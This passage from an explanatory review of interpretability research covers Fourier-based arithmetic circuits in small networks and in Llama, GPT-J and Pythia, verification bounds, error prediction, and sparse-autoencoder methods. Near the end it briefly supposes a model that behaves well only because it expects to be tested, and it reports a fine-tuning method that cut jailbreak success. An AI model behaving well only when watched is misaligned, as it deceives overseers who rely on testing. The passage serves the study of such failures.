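If each neuron handles one value of the angle $\phi$, the MLP's output is a sum that approximates this integral. Setting $u = w(a+b)/2$ and $v = wc$ gives a result proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the score the Fourier algorithm needs. In a network with constant attention, each neuron's input is also multiplied by $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$, so the result is multiplied by the absolute value of this factor, which gives the Pizza score.

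This could shorten a proof because the error in approximating an integral depends largely on how evenly the neurons' angles are spaced. A verifier could examine the neurons once and bound that error for all pairs of numbers, without running the MLP on each pair.

### What a bound covers

Proofs of this kind usually give a minimum accuracy averaged over a stated distribution of inputs. On other distributions the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose a proof shows that accuracy is at least $b$, and a new distribution makes no input more than $r$ times as likely as before. The new error rate is then at most

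$$r(1-b).$$

With $b = 95\%$ and $r = 10$, up to half the answers could be wrong, and with $r = 20$ all of them could be. There are 14,400 ways to choose two rearrangements of five objects, so a 95% guarantee on that task allows up to 720 wrong answers. A model given only those 720 inputs could get every answer wrong. A proof that the model is correct on every possible input would remove this problem, but a proof for lists of four numbers would not cover lists of five.

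Researchers have since applied verification software to larger networks, though for narrow behaviours. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a three-connection circuit that chooses the matching closing quotation mark in a network about the size of GPT-2. The circuit passed an equivalence check in all 1,280 cases, and a separate check covered small continuous changes of up to 0.01.

The proof for the extracted binary adder covers a much wider range of inputs, including numbers of any length, because the program repeats the same exact step for every pair of bits. If the carry is right after one step, it is right after the next. A similar proof for the original recurrent network would also have to show that small errors in its hidden state never build up enough to change a bit. For a transformer, it would have to show that attention stays sharp enough no matter how many positions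 are added.

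## Whether the findings carry over to large language models

The networks in the studies of extracted programs and proofs mostly perform a single task. A large language model has billions of parameters and handles an open-ended range of requests. It might contain the same mechanisms as the small networks, which would make analyses of those networks relevant to it. Researchers would still need to test whether knowing those mechanisms makes the large model more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

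### Trigonometry in ordinary addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Fourier algorithm in GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024). They asked each model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

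In all three models, the vector for a number $a$ is close to a linear function of

$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

with one cosine and one sine for each period $T$. A line and a circle together make a helix. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 sits in the same place as 7 and 87, so that circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 100 places 37 a little over a third of the way round.

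To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers ran a sum such as 12 + 5, replaced the vector for 12 with the helix's approximation of the vector for 37, and measured how much the score for 42, the new correct answer, rose. In GPT-J, at the most responsive layer, substituting the real vector for the new number raised the score by 8.34 on average, and substituting the helix's approximation raised it by 7.21. An approximation from principal component analysis with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and one from a polynomial by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal relevance.

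Attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider this compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. It is good evidence of how the models represent the sum but weaker evidence of how they compute it, because Pizza networks also produce scores that depend on the cosine of the summed angle. The helix was also a poorer description for some other tasks. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, principal components preserved more of the effect than the helix did.

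### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, came to a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and about two versions of Llama 3. In their view, the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. They examined individual neurons across all four arithmetic operations. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour, and 91% of these neurons matched a simple rule. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

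Together, rules like this can pick out a single answer. For 226 − 68, the neuron just described leaves 31 candidates. A second neuron that promotes answers ending in 8 would cut them to 158, 168 and 178, and a third that promotes answers from 140 to 160 would leave only 158. But a rule about last digits repeats every ten numbers, as the helix's period-10 circle does, and a rule about ranges depends on the slowly varying parts of the helix. The same neuron can therefore look like a heuristic on its own and like part of a trigonometric calculation when viewed with the rest of its layer. To that extent, the two accounts describe the same computation at different levels of detail, as the accounts of modular addition partly did.

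The two teams still disagree about how orderly the whole mechanism is, and Nikankin and colleagues say that Fourier features are only part of a more complex one. The difference matters for unfamiliar inputs because a true rotation would work equally well for every pair of numbers, while a collection of rules could work poorly for some pairs. Both teams ran their circuit experiments only on sums that the models got right and on numbers short enough to be a single token, so the results cannot distinguish these possibilities. GPT-J also represents numbers from 100 upwards in a distinctly different way from smaller ones, so an account fitted to numbers up to 99 may fail above that.

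Other researchers have connected such representations to errors. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication mistakes, reports that Štefánik and colleagues could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its output representation followed the expected sine waves. It also describes a "noisy quantisation" account of addition with numbers of around ten digits. On this account, the model holds the carry as a continuous signal, and noise sometimes pushes it across the boundary between two digits, so the mistakes tend to be off by one. This resembles the trouble small adders had with long carries, although the proposed cause is noise rather than a missing step.

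Modular addition allows the most direct comparison with the small networks, and the large model does it differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about hours, days and months. The small networks compute the remainder directly, whereas Llama first adds in base 10, using Fourier features, and then converts the sum. Asked which month comes five months after October, it adds 10 and 5 to get 15, then converts 15 to the third month, March. The paper traces part of this procedure to 28 neurons, which the model reuses for cycles of length 7, 12 and 24. An engineer who expected a larger version of the small networks' circuit would look for Fourier features with the wrong periods.

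Fourier features seem to be common. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that they appear throughout the language models it examined, but that whether a linear classifier can separate numbers by their remainders depends on the data, architecture, tokenisation and optimiser. In models trained on addition from scratch, the way the tokeniser splits numbers determines whether Fourier structure develops. The small networks' way of representing numbers thus carries over more reliably than their complete algorithm. The paper also mentions a 2025 result in which building Fourier features into a model by hand improved its learning of arithmetic. This is a practical use of the finding, though better learning does not necessarily mean better performance outside the training distribution.

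### Predicting which answers are right

The strongest evidence that mechanisms in a language model can help with unfamiliar inputs comes from a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used those mechanisms to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly. They began with existing accounts of how the model solves a task. To locate each account's key variable in the activations, they searched for directions whose values, when swapped between two inputs, changed the answer as the account predicted.

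One task for the first method, counterfactual simulation, is completing a sentence with a name. In "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to", the right name is Ann, the first one mentioned, so the key variable is "first".

1. The researchers run the model on the test sentence and record the part of its activations that should hold this variable.
2. They insert that part into the model's activations on another sentence, about different people, which it is known to complete correctly.
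3. If the test sentence produced a proper value, the model should now answer with the first name in the other sentence.
4. They repeat this with several sentences and use the rate of success as a forecast that the original answer is right.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute. A linear classifier reads the variable's value from the same directions, and its confidence is used to predict whether the model's answer is correct. If the activations lie between "first" and "second", or far from both, the answer is suspect.

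The study used five tasks and changed each in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task itself the same. Among them, PriceTag requires the model to judge whether an item's price falls between two limits, RAVEL tests factual knowledge, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows an instruction. The table shows one of the two changes for each task. The scores are on the same scale as in the bracket study, where 0.5 is chance. The confidence column shows the best of four variants.

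| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names, another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

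Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs. On ordinary PriceTag questions, the probe on the last prompt token scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. Someone choosing between them by those scores would have picked the probe, which fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed.

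Some of the benefit comes from knowing which representations to probe. An ordinary correctness probe trained on the causal directions scored 0.81 on names in another language, compared with 0.61 for the probe on the last token. But some early-layer representations predicted correctness poorly even though they strongly affected the answer, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

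This result can be reconciled with the study of 270 bracket classifiers, where attention heads could predict which rule a network had learned without helping to apply it. That study compared many networks, and a side effect of learning the right rule can distinguish one network from another. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to a single network. There is no obvious reason why a component that the network isn't using on a given input would indicate whether its answer is right.

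The method predicts errors but doesn't correct them, although a developer could send suspect answers to a person or a slower system. It also requires several runs of the model for every question and some prior account of the task. For MMLU, whose questions range from abstract algebra to international law, that account covered only the multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's own confidence was slightly more accurate than the method. The main comparison omits the alternative of asking the same question in several wordings and checking whether the answers agree. This would take about as much computation and require no access to the activations.

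### Sparse autoencoders and unfamiliar text

A method that needs no account of the task would be easier to apply widely. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used sparse autoencoders, the tool that earlier helped remove gender from a biography classifier, to measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model. For an activation vector $x$, with feature strengths $z_i$ and reconstruction $\hat x$, their energy score is

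$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on training text, and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active in that text. The first term grows when the features describe the activations badly, and the second grows when rare features are active. A feature active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, while one active half the time has a weight of zero.

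To get text that was definitely unfamiliar, the researchers trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then tested it on stories with typos added. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active in one layer. With typos in only 20% of words, the energy score reached 0.82 at separating altered from clean text, compared with 0.76 for Mahalanobis distance (a standard measure of how far a vector lies from the training data) and 0.57 for entropy. With typos in 80% of words, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance were both close to perfect.

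The researchers also used the energy score to choose training examples. Fine-tuning on the tenth of the altered texts with the highest energy gave a loss about 3% lower than fine-tuning on the tenth with the lowest. Choosing texts by Mahalanobis distance instead gave a 1.6% reduction. The improvement on unfamiliar text is real but small. The researchers describe the gains in Llama 3.1 8B as fairly minimal, probably because its training data already included plenty of typos.

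One experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its features on difficult inputs, which were transcripts from speech-recognition software, moved towards their average on easier inputs. The model was tested on answering questions about the transcripts.

| Text | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy transcripts | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Clean originals | 60.0% | 67.9% |

Suresh and colleagues point out that performance on the transcripts nearly reached the original model's level on clean text. But performance on clean text rose by almost as much, so the gap between the two only narrowed from 10.5 to 9.6 percentage points. Most of the gain was a general improvement at the task rather than extra robustness to noise. The same approach reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, from 46% to 7% on held-out prompts, with almost no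 loss on MMLU and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. However, the held-out prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. Neither comparison includes a model fine-tuned on the same examples without the autoencoder, which is the control needed to attribute the gains to the features.

The energy score also makes little use of interpretation, and Suresh and colleagues stress that it does not require knowing what any single feature means. Its success would show that internal statistics are useful, which is a weaker claim than saying that understanding the model is useful.

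### Repairing one comparison

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tried a repair similar to the small-model edits. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released in 2024, output that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the question came in a question-and-answer format, but gave the correct answer in a plainer format. Copying whole layers of activations from the plain version into the failing one produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 produced the right answer in all 1,000 trials. According to the paper, copying any eight of the layer's even-numbered heads was enough, but copying seven was not.

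The thousand trials essentially repeated one test, because the model ran at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words. They are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. The error appeared in only two of them, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11, and the repair worked only on the first. Sandoval nevertheless reports a success rate of 80% across pairs. The repair also needs activations from the same question in the plain format, which the model already answers correctly, so anyone able to apply the repair could just use that format instead. The experiment suggests that layer 10 has a causal role in this particular mistake, but it gives no reason to expect better comparisons in general.

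### Pragmatic and ambitious research

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, which also needed less computation. The autoencoder-based classifier might have been expected to generalise better if the features correspond to real concepts. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders but still considered them useful for some purposes, such as exploring unfamiliar data.

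Later that year, the team set out a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They proposed starting from a concrete safety problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest method first, even if that method involves no reverse-engineering. They would accept a partial understanding if it improved the result, and would treat an elegant explanation that improved nothing as a warning sign.

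In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for the older goal of fully understanding how networks work, partly because a model's behaviour may fit several explanations with very different consequences. For example, a model that behaves well because it has good aims could give the same answers as one that behaves well because it expects to be tested. Supporters of this programme would not expect early benefits on tasks where a linear probe is already nearly perfect.

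Barez and colleagues list the two programmes among six orientations in current research, alongside others that study how mechanisms form during training or that automate the analysis. They give safety as the motive for much of this work but say it is unclear whether present methods can deal with the failures that behavioural testing misses. The ambitious programme most needs to show that they can. The bracket classifiers show that behavioural testing can miss real failures, though a few well-chosen test strings could expose the ones in that case. DeepMind's result counts against one tool, not against reverse-engineering in general, but it is fair to expect either programme to do better than a simple baseline, and the repair of 9.8 and 9.11 would not.

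### What changes with scale

Even a much better tool would face difficulties that the small networks were designed to avoid. Sorting and addition have exact rules, but nobody has an equally exact rule for deciding whether a request is harmful or a summary is fair. Huang and colleagues predicted errors best where someone had already worked out the variables involved, and their advantage shrank on MMLU, where the questions shared only a format.

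It is also hard to know which inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Suresh and colleagues had to build a small model to be sure that typos were new to it, and their results became less clear when they returned to Llama. Performance can fall even on inputs that are merely uncommon, as it did when typos in 5% of the words cut Llama's MMLU accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. A fall in accuracy therefore does not show whether an input is outside the training distribution or is a harder version of something familiar.

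Finally, a developer usually has only one large model, so a survey of many comparable models, like the 270 in the bracket study, is rarely possible. Researchers can fine-tune many copies from the same pretrained weights, but repeating the pretraining is too expensive, and models from different companies differ in much more than their seeds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* accordingly limits its claims to the one model it analysed. Predicting errors input by input, as Huang and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem because a single model can answer thousands of questions. However, the same directions may not hold the same variables in the next version of the model, so researchers would have to find and test them again.
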